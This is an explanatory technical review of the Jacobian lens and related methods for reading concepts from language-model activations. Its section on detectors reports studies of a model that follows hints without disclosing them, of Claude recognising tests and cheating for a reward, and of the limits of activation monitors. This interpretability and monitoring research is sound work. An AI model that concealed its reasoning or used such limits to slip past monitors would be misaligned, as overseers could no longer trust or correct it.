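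The restriction to a few vectors is essential. Without it, countless combinations of J-lens vectors could reproduce the same activation exactly, because Qwen3.6-27B has nearly 50 times as many tokens as dimensions. *J-Space* usually allows up to 25 vectors and calls the set of activations that such sums can produce the J-space. To choose this limit, the researchers added vectors until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction did. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors added before stopping was about 25.

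The sum accounts for at most about 10 percent of the variation in Claude's activations, and most of the rest has no single-word label. A decomposition that lists Japan, food and capital therefore describes only the part of the activation that can be put into single words.

### What a lens costs to fit

A backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients in training, finds how sensitive one number in the last layer is to every number in all earlier layers, without nudging them one at a time. Fitting a lens takes one backward pass per dimension for each passage. For Qwen3.6-27B, that means 5,120 passes per passage, or about 5 million for the 1,000 passages in Anthropic's recipe. The finished matrices contain about 1.7 billion numbers if the lens covers all 64 layers.

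The J-lens can be fitted on far fewer passages. Gurnee and colleagues fitted it on only 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens. More text brought modest improvements. One likely reason is that a 128-token passage contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over. *Towards Surfacing Model Algorithms with Meta-Tokens* describes a working lens for Qwen3.6-27B fitted on 25 passages of that length, excluding the first four tokens of each, where activations were abnormally large.

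The engineer's analysis measured fitting time and error on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. On a single L4, a modest data-centre graphics card, fitting took 40 minutes for 100 passages and would take about 6.7 hours for 1,000. The random error shrank with the square root of the number of passages, so ten times as much text reduces it by a factor of about three. Layer 4 had roughly four times the error of layer 20, so it would need about 16 times as many passages to reach the same precision. One matrix may also be a bad approximation to many nonlinear layers, and more text can't fix that source of error. *J-Lens*, the failed replication on GPT-2, found that the J-lens still performed worse than the logit lens after refitting on more data.

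Once the lens is fitted, reading one layer takes only about 2 percent more arithmetic than the logit lens, because multiplying by the unembedding accounts for nearly all of the computation. On GPT-2 medium, a full readout of one layer at every token would add about 17 percent to the model's own computation. Checking 1,000 chosen words at five layers would add less than 2 percent.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried many variations of the recipe, and most made little difference:

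- They usually measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts. With plain averaging, this version was slightly better at finding intermediates.
- Holding the attention patterns fixed, so that a nudge could change what attention moves but not where it looks, sometimes gave vectors with a larger effect on the model's output.
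- Using medians in place of averages, or leaving out certain positions, brought no meaningful improvement.

One change did help on GPT-2 medium, where the plain J-lens was worse than the logit lens at matching the model's next token. The engineer traced this to a few directions that J amplified about ten times as much as the residual stream's direct path did, which favoured grammar and punctuation over content. The change replaces J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ a chosen number, to blend the J-lens with the logit lens. At layer 12, the blend scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275. This test measured only next-token matching on one small model, so it doesn't show that the blend is better at finding Japan.

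### The August analysis: a regression after all?

The contrast between derivatives and regressions has a complication. Yan and colleagues, at Alibaba, prove that the two coincide under one condition. They consider the function f that takes an activation h to the average of the last-layer activations that follow. The best straight-line prediction of f(h) from h has the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

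If h follows a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve), Stein's lemma, a result from statistics, implies that the average Jacobian of f equals W*. The J-lens would then be the best linear prediction of what the model will represent at the end.

The France example shows why the condition matters. There, x was always 0 or 1, so it was never near 0.5, the threshold at which the score for "Paris" jumps. If x instead followed a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, some activations would lie at the threshold, where a tiny change in x has a large effect on the score. The average derivative and the regression slope for Paris would then both be about 0.8, so the J-lens would report the consequence along with the intermediate, as a regression does. Its ability to separate the two therefore depends partly on activations not being Gaussian.

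Real activations are far from Gaussian, since a few of their numbers can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) raises this as its main objection to the account. Yan and colleagues include a correction term for non-Gaussian activations, so the objection applies to treating the J-lens as approximately a regression, not to the proof. The theorem also treats the final state as a function of one activation, although it depends on the other positions as well. Because the activations at "is" and "sushi" vary together, a regression can credit "is" with an effect that comes from "sushi", whereas a derivative with respect to the activation at "is" holds the one at "sushi" fixed.

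Yan and colleagues attribute the J-lens's failure in early layers to the correction term and the error of any linear approximation. Both errors shrank towards the last layer of Qwen3-8B. This is plausible, since an early activation passes through many more nonlinear layers.

A small share of the position pairs contributed most to the average, accounting for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one just after it, where the lens mainly reflects the next few words. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

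Yan and colleagues propose averaging only over the strongest pairs. On Qwen3-8B, the average count of intermediates found rose from 18.7 with all pairs to 22.1 with the top 20 percent. The top 10 percent gave about the same result, but the top 1 percent was worse than using all pairs. The gains came mostly from multilingual prompts, arithmetic and misspelled words. On two-hop questions the count went from 16.6 to 16.4, so the filter offers no visible help with the sushi question. They describe the work as in progress and tested the filter on one model.

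### The October analysis: what survives the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues ask which directions J amplifies, without assuming anything about the distribution of activations. Take a direction v of length one, nudge the model along it, and record the effect on the last layer in many contexts and at many later positions. The size of the averaged effect is a product of three factors:

‖J · v‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

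Magnitude is the average size of the individual effects. Lag coherence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the effects on different later positions align in direction. The topic of a document should score high, while a word's part of speech should score low because it changes from word to word. Context coherence also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the effects agree across different texts. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any model.

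A direction with magnitude 2 and coherences of 0.9 and 0.8 has a product of 1.44. Another with magnitude 5 and coherences of 0.4 and 0.3 has a product of 0.6. The weaker but more coherent direction therefore has more than twice the weight in J.

All three factors are averages over a large body of text. Japan may matter for only one step of the sushi question, but in most texts that mention Japan it stays relevant for many words. That can be enough for J to preserve its direction and for the lens to find it in the question. Ostrow and colleagues similarly explain one of Anthropic's results by saying that the lens favours concepts that persist from one position to the next. In that experiment, Claude had to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" topped the J-lens readout across a range of layers.

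None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. To prove this, Ostrow and colleagues construct a model with two directions. Nudges along one always have the same effect, while the effect of nudges along the other flips sign between contexts and from token to token, so it averages to zero. The lens therefore detects only the first direction, and J is the same whether that direction accounts for 1 percent or 99 percent of the variation in activations. The theory is thus compatible with the finding that the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, but doesn't predict it.

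The factors describe the directions that J amplifies most, called its singular directions, which aren't tied to particular words. A token's J-lens vector is a mixture of these directions. Each contributes in proportion to how strongly J amplifies it and how closely its effect on the last layer matches the token's row in W_U. The J-lens vector for "Japan" can therefore be weak even if the model represents the country well, since few directions consistently lead to that word.

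Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They fitted each lens on Wikipedia articles and measured its 50 strongest directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, these directions were more coherent than random ones, and all three factors declined steadily down the ranking. The useful finding is that the preference carries over to other kinds of text, since a large product on the Wikipedia text would follow from the definition alone. The tests covered only one layer per model, and the lenses, unlike Anthropic's, left out effects on the present position.

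A more controlled test used small two-layer transformers that predicted sequences generated by three hidden variables. The researchers set how long each variable persisted, how quickly it rotated through its states and how often the context reversed its meaning. The lens generally ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted. The results for context coherence fit least well, because the trained transformers handled the most context-dependent variable more consistently than the theory predicted.

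The theory also suggests a family of related lenses. The ordinary J-lens gives effects at all distances equal weight, which cancels any effect that alternates from one token to the next. Ostrow and colleagues multiply the effect at a distance of τ tokens by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. Setting ω to 0 gives the ordinary lens, and other values pick out effects that change at a particular rate. In the toy transformers, changing ω brought out the variables that rotated at the matching speed. Such a lens might pick out syntax in a language model, but Ostrow and colleagues varied ω only on the toy task.

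## How early the concept can be read, in which models, and how often the readout misleads

The J-lens formula applies to any layer, but its readouts make sense only in some of them. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they are mostly noise for about the first third of the layers. From about 38 to 92 percent of the model's depth, a range called the workspace band, they show concepts such as Japan. After that, they show the next word. In the sushi question, the start of the band limits how early an observer can see "Japan" and how many layers then remain for replacing it.

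### Three ranges of layers in Claude

The evidence for these ranges in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes from 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered so that layer 38 is 38 percent of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues first compared the J-lens vectors of different layers. At each layer, they measured how similar each token's vector was to every other token's, then compared these patterns between layers with a statistic called centered kernel alignment. If "Japan" is close to "Korea" and far from "spoon" at two layers, that counts toward a match, even if all the vectors have rotated in between. The layers formed a block covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short final one.

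Four other measurements change at about the same depths:

| Measurement | First third | Workspace band | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top token matches the model's next word | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Same top token at neighbouring positions | About chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions that the J-lens vectors fill | Small | Large | Larger still |

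Excess kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values stand out from the rest. It is 0 for a bell curve, and about 95 if 99 tokens score 0 and one scores 10. A value near zero in the early layers means the scores look much like random noise, with no token clearly ahead.

The third row helps separate topics from predictions. A topic such as Japan can stay at the top of the readout for several consecutive positions, while the predicted next word changes at almost every position.

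The last row suggests that the lens itself may be unreliable in the early layers. The J-lens vectors for the whole vocabulary lie in a small subspace there, so the lens has limited ability to tell tokens apart, whatever the activation contains.

The boundary percentages are approximate. Measuring only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and in some models they are more gradual. Gurnee and colleagues chose the upper boundary after seeing the data, without a principled definition of where concepts end and predictions begin. Next-word predictions sometimes appear inside the band.

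The J-lens outperforms the logit lens most in the early part of the band, from 38 to 58 percent of the model's depth. From about 62 percent, the logit lens starts to show useful intermediates too, and the two readouts converge. In a 64-layer model with the same proportions, the J-lens could therefore show "Japan" up to about 15 layers earlier than the logit lens.

### Blending two countries

All of these measurements use the J-lens, so the first third could look empty simply because the lens fails there. To check, Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment whose main measurement doesn't involve the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. In place of a single token's starting vector, or embedding, the model received a weighted mixture of two:

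e = (1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

If B is France and A is China, then α = 0 gives plain France, α = 1 gives plain China and α = 0.3 gives a blend that is mostly France. With 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the researchers measured how far the activation at the blended position had moved from its value for plain B towards its value for plain A:

share = ⟨h_α − h_B, h_A − h_B⟩ / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

By definition, the share is 0 for plain France and 1 for plain China. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α, so a blend with 30 percent China had a share of roughly 0.3. From about layer 38, the share stayed near 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped to nearly 1, so the activation represented one country or the other even though the input was a mixture.

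The model settles on a country gradually, over many layers. If the share followed α exactly, moving it from 10 to 90 percent would take a 0.8 rise in α. The rise actually needed shrank steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so the switch between countries began to sharpen well before the band. For the most ambiguous blends, most shares in the early layers were close to 50 percent. By about halfway through the model, the part of the activation along J-lens vectors had settled on one country in most trials, while the rest of the activation had not yet settled in many. Both parts had settled by the middle of the band.

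Global workspace theory predicts something similar in brains. In its neuronal version, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden all-or-none amplification of one interpretation. The blending experiment suggests that something changes in Claude near the start of the band, regardless of the lens. However, a stack of nonlinear layers might sharpen a blended input without having a workspace, so the main evidence for the link is that both changes occur at about the same depth. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* grants that the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions, but warns that it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of such results.

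The experiment also found readable countries in the first third of the layers, though not for ambiguous inputs. When the input was a single unblended country, its name appeared in the J-lens readout after only a few layers.

### Two Qwen models

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote the review at Anthropic's request and received a draft of the paper in advance, which gave him time to replicate the J-lens on Qwen3.6-27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted it on 25 passages and found broadly the same phenomena as in Claude. A coding agent given the paper implemented the method fairly well. Nanda still recommends testing any new lens on questions the model can answer without written reasoning.

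The team also tried a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Fitting a lens on four passages took about an hour on eight data-centre graphics cards. The lens did reasonably well on the tests, though the team didn't check it closely.

The readouts for Qwen3.6-27B showed a pattern that the Anthropic paper had not described. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. Several that mean roughly "what does it mean" or "this sentence" appeared where the type of text was unclear. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," for example, they appeared at the line break, and "song" or "poem" soon followed. They were much rarer when extra text made the genre clear. Nanda's best guess is that they reflect a real process of working out what kind of text it is, but the finding is preliminary. An unexpected token in the readout for the sushi prompt may therefore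 describe what the model is doing with the sentence rather than its subject.

*Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, a model card for a lens on a 36-layer model, gives a smaller example. On the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", "Italy" and its Chinese equivalent appeared at layers 18 to 26, and the Chinese word for "euro" was at the top by layer 27. The intermediate concept came before the answer, as Japan did before Tokyo, and was visible around the third quarter of the model. Italy may have become readable earlier, because the lens doesn't cover layers 10 to 17.

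The card suggests a workspace band from layer 9 to layer 27, but the evidence for those boundaries is weak. One criterion was that excess kurtosis should be at least half its peak. The peak was 1.61 and the lowest value was 0.94, so every measured layer met it, and the suggested band is the full range of layers measured. The kurtosis also fell between layers 9 and 21 before rising again, unlike the pattern in Claude. These figures came from a pilot lens fitted on 100 passages, not the final one fitted on 1,000.

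### The R-lens changes the backward pass

In August 2026, a successor called the R-lens extended readouts to earlier layers. Errors can accumulate as the backward pass that computes a Jacobian works its way down to the early layers. The R-lens keeps the J-lens's averaging and its readout formula but changes the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The model's own computation stays exactly the same. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the model card for the released lenses, lists three changes for ordinary models:

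- **Rescaling.** Before each attention block or MLP, the model divides the activation by its size. Strengthening an activation along its own direction therefore has no effect on the result: (3, 4) and (3.03, 4.04) both become (0.6, 0.8). The R-lens treats the size as fixed at 5, so the second activation becomes (0.606, 0.808) and the nudge counts.
- **The nonlinear function.** Inside the MLP, some numbers z pass through the function z · σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. At z = −2 its slope is −0.09, so a slight increase in z lowers the output. The R-lens treats σ(z) as a constant and uses 0.12 instead.
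- **Products.** The MLP multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the activation. If they are 2 and 3, raising each by 1 percent raises the product by about 2 percent. The R-lens gives each number half the credit, which brings the total back to 1 percent.

The R-lens therefore no longer measures the exact first-order effect of a nudge. The released lenses make it easy to test whether the approximation is more useful than the exact derivative. The card lists J-lenses and R-lenses for eight open models with about 4 billion to 280 billion parameters. Each pair uses the same 25 passages, so only the backward pass differs.

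The developers tested both lenses on five kinds of prompts with known intermediates, including two-hop questions, misspelled words and rhymes. They counted how often the intermediate was among the top ten tokens at each layer. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest model with an ordinary architecture or on the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It did better on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion of them for each token.

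The sushi question was one of the developers' examples:

| Token in the prompt | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan" (after "Michael") | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | Layer 4 | Never at this token |
| "Verona" | Italy | First around layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000 |

The J-lens did eventually find the concept in most cases, so the R-lens is more useful for following a computation from layer to layer than for detecting whether a concept is present. "Italy" is an exception because it was readable only in early layers, where the J-lens missed it.

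To check that the R-lens vectors affect the model's answers, the developers removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the activations at the second-to-last token of 30 two-hop questions. They compared accuracy before and after the removal, sampling eight answers per question each time. Removing the R-lens direction usually reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. The only exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models, and only when the removal was limited to the first half of the layers. This is good evidence that the R-lens finds more of what the model uses. However, the drop could also be larger because removing the R-lens direction removes more of the activation. A comparison with random removals of the same size could rule this out.

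The developers also estimated the earliest layer at which any lens could work. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take an activation as input, to distinguish ten items in a category, such as ten famous athletes, and found the first layer where the probes were at least 99 percent accurate. The R-lens found its concepts closer to that layer than the J-lens did. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the R-lens succeeded on landmarks at an earlier layer than the probes did, and because a probe may identify Michael Jordan from the name alone, before the model has retrieved basketball.

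### Are the early layers empty?

Gurnee and colleagues left open two explanations for the blank readout in the first third of the layers. These layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or they may contain them in a form that the J-lens can't read. The R-lens's developers reject the first explanation because their lens gives sensible words at those depths.

This seems right for at least some concepts in the open models tested, but the examples mostly involve words closely associated with the token at the same position. "Verona" brings up "Italy", a misspelled word brings up its correct spelling, and "fourth" brings up "fifth". A model can retrieve such associations before it has worked out what the question asks. The readout of "Japan" above "sushi" at layer 2 may therefore be an automatic association that the model would make even in a sentence that didn't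 require it.

Early layers may thus contain readable associations, while the model selects one interpretation later, as in the blended-country experiment. The two findings come from different models, so this is only a plausible way to combine them. Running the blending experiment on Qwen3.6-27B and reading it with both lenses would test this directly.

The apparent boundaries also depend on the lens. When the developers repeated Anthropic's comparison of layers on Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens vectors formed four or five blocks and the R-lens vectors formed two or three. The 38 and 92 percent boundaries from Claude are therefore poor guides to where to look in another model.

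Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further improvement, the J++ lens, which adopts the R-lens's backward pass and deals with noisy positions in the average. It groups similar activations at each layer, fits a Jacobian to each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. It also filters out tokens that keep appearing without good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, the J++ lens surfaced intermediates more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

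### The failure on GPT-2

The J-lens did not work on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The older logit lens did better at every layer of GPT-2 small and at every layer of GPT-2 medium except the first, where the two methods nearly tied, with ranks of 221 and 220.

A programming error is an unlikely explanation. The experimenter confirmed that the J-lens gave exactly the same output as the logit lens when J was the identity matrix. The computed Jacobians also matched the effects of actual nudges with a relative error below one in a million.

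The main test used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model would write next. In GPT-2 small, that token's median rank in the logit lens was between 1 and 43 at every layer. In the J-lens, it was in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. Fitting the J-lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still ranked the token lower than the logit lens did at every layer.

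A second test covered tokens one to five positions further ahead, where the J-lens should have had an advantage. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it typically gave the correct tokens 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability than the logit lens did, a gap of about 8 to 9 natural-log units. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5.0 units for the nearest token and 7.3 for the furthest. By these figures, the gap was smaller in the larger model and grew only with distance, although the experimenter took them as a sign that the problem grows with model size.

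Both tests scored words the text was about to contain, but the main use of the J-lens is to find unspoken intermediates such as Japan. On Claude, too, the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the next word, but it was the best at finding intermediates. The result for later words is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens explicitly averages over effects on later positions. However, GPT-2 medium has only about a twentieth of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the logit lens works unusually well on the GPT-2 family. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the lenses that work on Qwen, though it is a good reason to test each new lens before using it.

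### Common words and other false leads

The GPT-2 experiments also exposed a more general problem, which is that a lens can rank the right word highly partly because the word is common. Both lenses use the model's final rescaling and unembedding. In GPT-2, these steps add a token-specific constant, positive or negative, to each token's score, whatever the activation contains. The experimenter found a correlation of 0.66 between this constant and the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text.

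Subtracting the constant worsened the correct token's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 in the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 in the J-lens. The logit lens still ranked the correct token higher than the J-lens at every layer, so the constant had made both sets of ranks misleading without changing which lens did better.

In another test, the experimenter kept only the largest 1 percent of the numbers in J and set the rest to zero. The J-lens stopped responding to the prompt, yet its score improved, and it seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. Across all 60 prompts, it had only nine different top tokens, all fillers such as commas and spaces. The score improved because commas are often a decent guess for the next token. The remaining nonzero numbers in J came largely from dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are always abnormally large.

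A simple precaution is to run the lens on unrelated prompts. If "Japan" ranks just as highly in a passage about plumbing, its rank in the sushi prompt means little.

Other errors are easier to spot. In early layers, the J-lens on open models often lists strings of asterisks or dots, word fragments, and words unrelated to the text. The R-lens produces far fewer of these. Even within Claude's workspace band, Gurnee and colleagues found some readouts they couldn't interpret. They don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise. They also haven't measured how common such readouts are.

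Plausible words in the readout can mislead too, because related concepts tend to appear together. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked whether each word appeared among the top 25 tokens at any layer of the band. After "shark" alone, the readout included "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was readable after Claude had read only the first few. Likewise, "Korea" in the readout of the sushi prompt could mean that the model is representing East Asian countries rather than considering Korea as an answer.

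The same experiment showed that the lens can easily miss information available to the model. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were visible at any one point, and only one or two in a single layer. The rest had dropped out of the readout, although the model could still access them through attention.

A word can also appear in the readout because the prompt mentions it. In another experiment, Claude copied an unrelated sentence after a prompt that named a concept. The concept reached the top of the readout in most trials, even without an instruction to think about it. Telling Claude not to think about it left the rate about the same, whereas calling it irrelevant to the task reduced the rate considerably. The sushi question avoids this problem because "Japan" isn't in the prompt.

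### From readout to detector

An observer who already knows what to look for can tolerate a few odd words in the readout. Detecting hidden behaviour with a lens is harder, because the lens has to distinguish cases where the behaviour is present from similar cases where it isn't.

A reader of Nanda's review posted such a test in the comments. It used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes followed hints without disclosing it, and the commenter knew which transcripts were affected. The commenter pre-registered the test, fixing the analysis before seeing the results. The J-lens scored 0.746 on new data. A baseline that only counted the words in the transcript, giving rare words more weight, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the pre-registered margin for success.

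If these are areas under the ROC curve, the usual measure for detectors, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one affected and one unaffected transcript, the lens would correctly identify the affected one about 75 percent of the time, and the word count 69 percent. The lens would then do better than chance, but not clearly better than the word count, which a simple program can compute from the text.

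The commenter also ran a control with matching prompts that contained no hint, keeping the labels from the hinted versions. There was no hidden behaviour to find, so a good detector should have scored 0.5. The J-lens scored 0.591, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter counted this as chance, but the whole interval is above 0.5, so some of the lens's apparent success may have come from differences between the prompts. When the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, the lens scored 0.620, and when they removed random text of the same length, it scored 0.59. The commenter took this as a sign that the lens doesn't depend on the written reasoning, although both scores are close to the control's.

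Gurnee and colleagues built a detector to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested. Their score compares how strongly the J-lens shows "fictional" and "simulation" with how strongly it shows 100 unrelated words. They checked the score against the natural-language autoencoder, a tool that trains a model to describe activations in sentences. The two agreed fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.853.

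That would still produce many false alarms, because the autoencoder flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80 percent of the flagged positions would also catch about 26 percent of the others, giving about 158 correct alarms and more than 24,000 false ones. Some of the disagreements may be the autoencoder's mistakes, because it isn't a reliable ground truth.

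The score works better for comparing groups of transcripts. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. However, four of the 16 kinds of evaluation didn't score above ordinary coding sessions.

The researchers also gave J-lens readouts to an AI agent that investigates other models' behaviour, and asked it to judge 18 claims about what Claude was representing in six transcripts. In four of the transcripts, the agent did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder. On one about cheating for a reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 with the autoencoder. The J-lens readout contained "reward", but that word alone couldn't establish whether Claude knew it had achieved a hidden goal. The comparison was biased towards the autoencoder because the correct answers came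 from earlier work with that tool.

Nanda concludes that the J-lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. In one case that impressed him, Claude Opus 4.5 had ignored fabricated search results without explanation. The J-lens readout on those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", suggesting that Claude had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads. Nanda wouldn't have thought of that explanation from the transcript alone. Other methods can then test it, and Nanda recommends treating the readout itself as some evidence, but not conclusive.

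Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for choosing which transcripts to examine more closely, since it takes little compute and people can read its output directly. They don't consider it sufficient for monitoring a model. A harmful plan may have no single-token name, and a behaviour that training has made automatic may not pass through the concepts the lens can read.

Lindsey (2026) nonetheless argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey gives this shift as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes safety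 work that can produce results within about 18 months.

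## Concepts versus words: other languages and names of several tokens

All the lenses described so far produce a list of tokens. If "Japan" ranks first, the model may be representing the country, or it may only be getting ready to write the English word. These possibilities are hard to tell apart when the question and answer are both in English, but easier when the model works in another language, where the country has a different name, or when a concept has no token of its own, as with "black hole".

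### English words in the middle of a translation

Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 on simple multilingual tasks, such as translating one word. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) report in *Separating Tongue from Thought* that the logit lens showed the English word in the middle layers, whatever the input and output languages, and the word in the target language only in the very last layers. For example, a model translating the French word for "book" into Chinese would show the English word "book" before the Chinese one. One explanation is that Llama-2 translates through English.

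Another possibility is that English tokens score higher. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for the concept of a book and the second for the French language. In the unembedding, the row for "book" is (0.9, 0.1) and the row for "livre" is (0.6, 0.8).

| Layer | Activation | Scores: book, livre | Probabilities: book, livre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (5, 0) | 4.5, 3.0 | 82%, 18% |
| Late | (5, 4) | 4.9, 6.2 | 21%, 79% |

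The middle layer represents the concept of a book in no particular language, and a later layer adds that the answer should be in French. The readout still gives the English word before the French one, because the row for "book" lies closer to the concept than the row for the French word.

There are two reasons to expect this in Llama-2. Most of its training text was English, so it was trained far more on producing a concept's English name. Its vocabulary also splits many words of other languages into several tokens. "Nuage", the French word for cloud, begins with the token "nu", which can also begin unrelated words, so the row for "nu" can't point very specifically towards clouds. A logit-lens readout can't distinguish between the two explanations. To do that, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and look at the output.

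### Changing the language without the concept

Dumas and colleagues did this in Llama-2-7B by copying activations between translation prompts, a technique called activation patching. Each prompt gave five word pairs as examples and then a new word to translate. One prompt asked for "book" to go from German into Italian, the other for "lemon" to go from French into Chinese. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the book prompt, at one layer, and put it in the same place in the lemon prompt. The later layers then ran as usual. The answer depended on the layer:

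| Layer of the copied activation | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In the early layers, the copied activation did not affect the answer. By layer 12 it contained the output language but not yet the word to translate, so the model still took "lemon" from earlier in its own prompt and wrote it in Italian. By layer 17 it contained both the language and the word. These results are averages over 200 prompt pairs, with about 40 different concepts on each side.

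The middle row shows that the language can change while the concept stays the same. It doesn't yet show that the model represents the concept independently of language, because the model might represent "the French word for lemon" and use a separate procedure to turn French words into Italian ones.

To test this, Dumas and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the word for "book" in prompts with different input languages, averaged them, and put the average in place of the activation for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each language had its own representation of a book, the average should be a mixture that the model can't use. If the representations share a common part, averaging leaves that part at full strength and dilutes the rest. With five languages, for example, anything specific to German would shrink to a fifth.

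Llama-2-7B translated the averaged concept correctly, and better than a concept taken from a single language. The replacement worked when it began at any layer up to 15. When it began later, the model had already copied "lemon" to the last position, and the answer stayed "lemon". Averaging may have helped simply by removing noise, such as a second meaning that a word has in only one language. But if the model represented the concept separately in each language, averaging should have made the translations worse.

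Dumas and colleagues found the same result in six other models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B. The models could also write a definition of an averaged concept, which takes more than producing one matching word.

The order of the two steps may depend on the task. Fierro and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall in several languages and found the opposite order, with the concept entering before the language. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge this. The sushi question is closer to factual recall than to translation, so we can't use layer 12 of Llama-2-7B to predict where "Japan" becomes language-neutral.

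### Swapping "big" for "long" in a Chinese question

Copying a whole activation shows that the activation contains the concept, but not which direction represents it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment on Claude that used directions the J-lens had labelled with English words. The prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and Claude answered with the Chinese word for "big". In the middle layers, the readout listed the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese".

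Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "big" and "bigger" in the activations with those of "long" and "longer", and Claude answered with the Chinese word for "long". The directions with English labels therefore affect an answer in Chinese, which the logit-lens readouts of Llama-2 could not establish.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in these layers, but the swap would have worked equally well if the direction stood for size in any language. The J-lens names a direction after the token that the direction promotes most consistently across many texts. If most of those texts are in English, a language-neutral direction for bigness will get the English label "big". This reading fits the lens for Qwen3-8B, where "Italy" appeared in the middle layers together with its Chinese equivalent. It also fits the separate appearance of "Chinese"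 in Claude's readout, because a model with a language-neutral "big" has to represent the output language somewhere else.

This was a single prompt, without a success rate. Repeating the swap in the same layers with the J-lens vectors for the Chinese words could probe the question further. If those vectors worked just as well, English would have no special role.

### Black hole or black coffee

A readout that ranks single tokens is harder to interpret when a concept's name takes several tokens. One prompt in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* asks what to call the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth. That token would fit "black coffee" equally well, so someone who didn't know the answer would have to guess the rest of the name.

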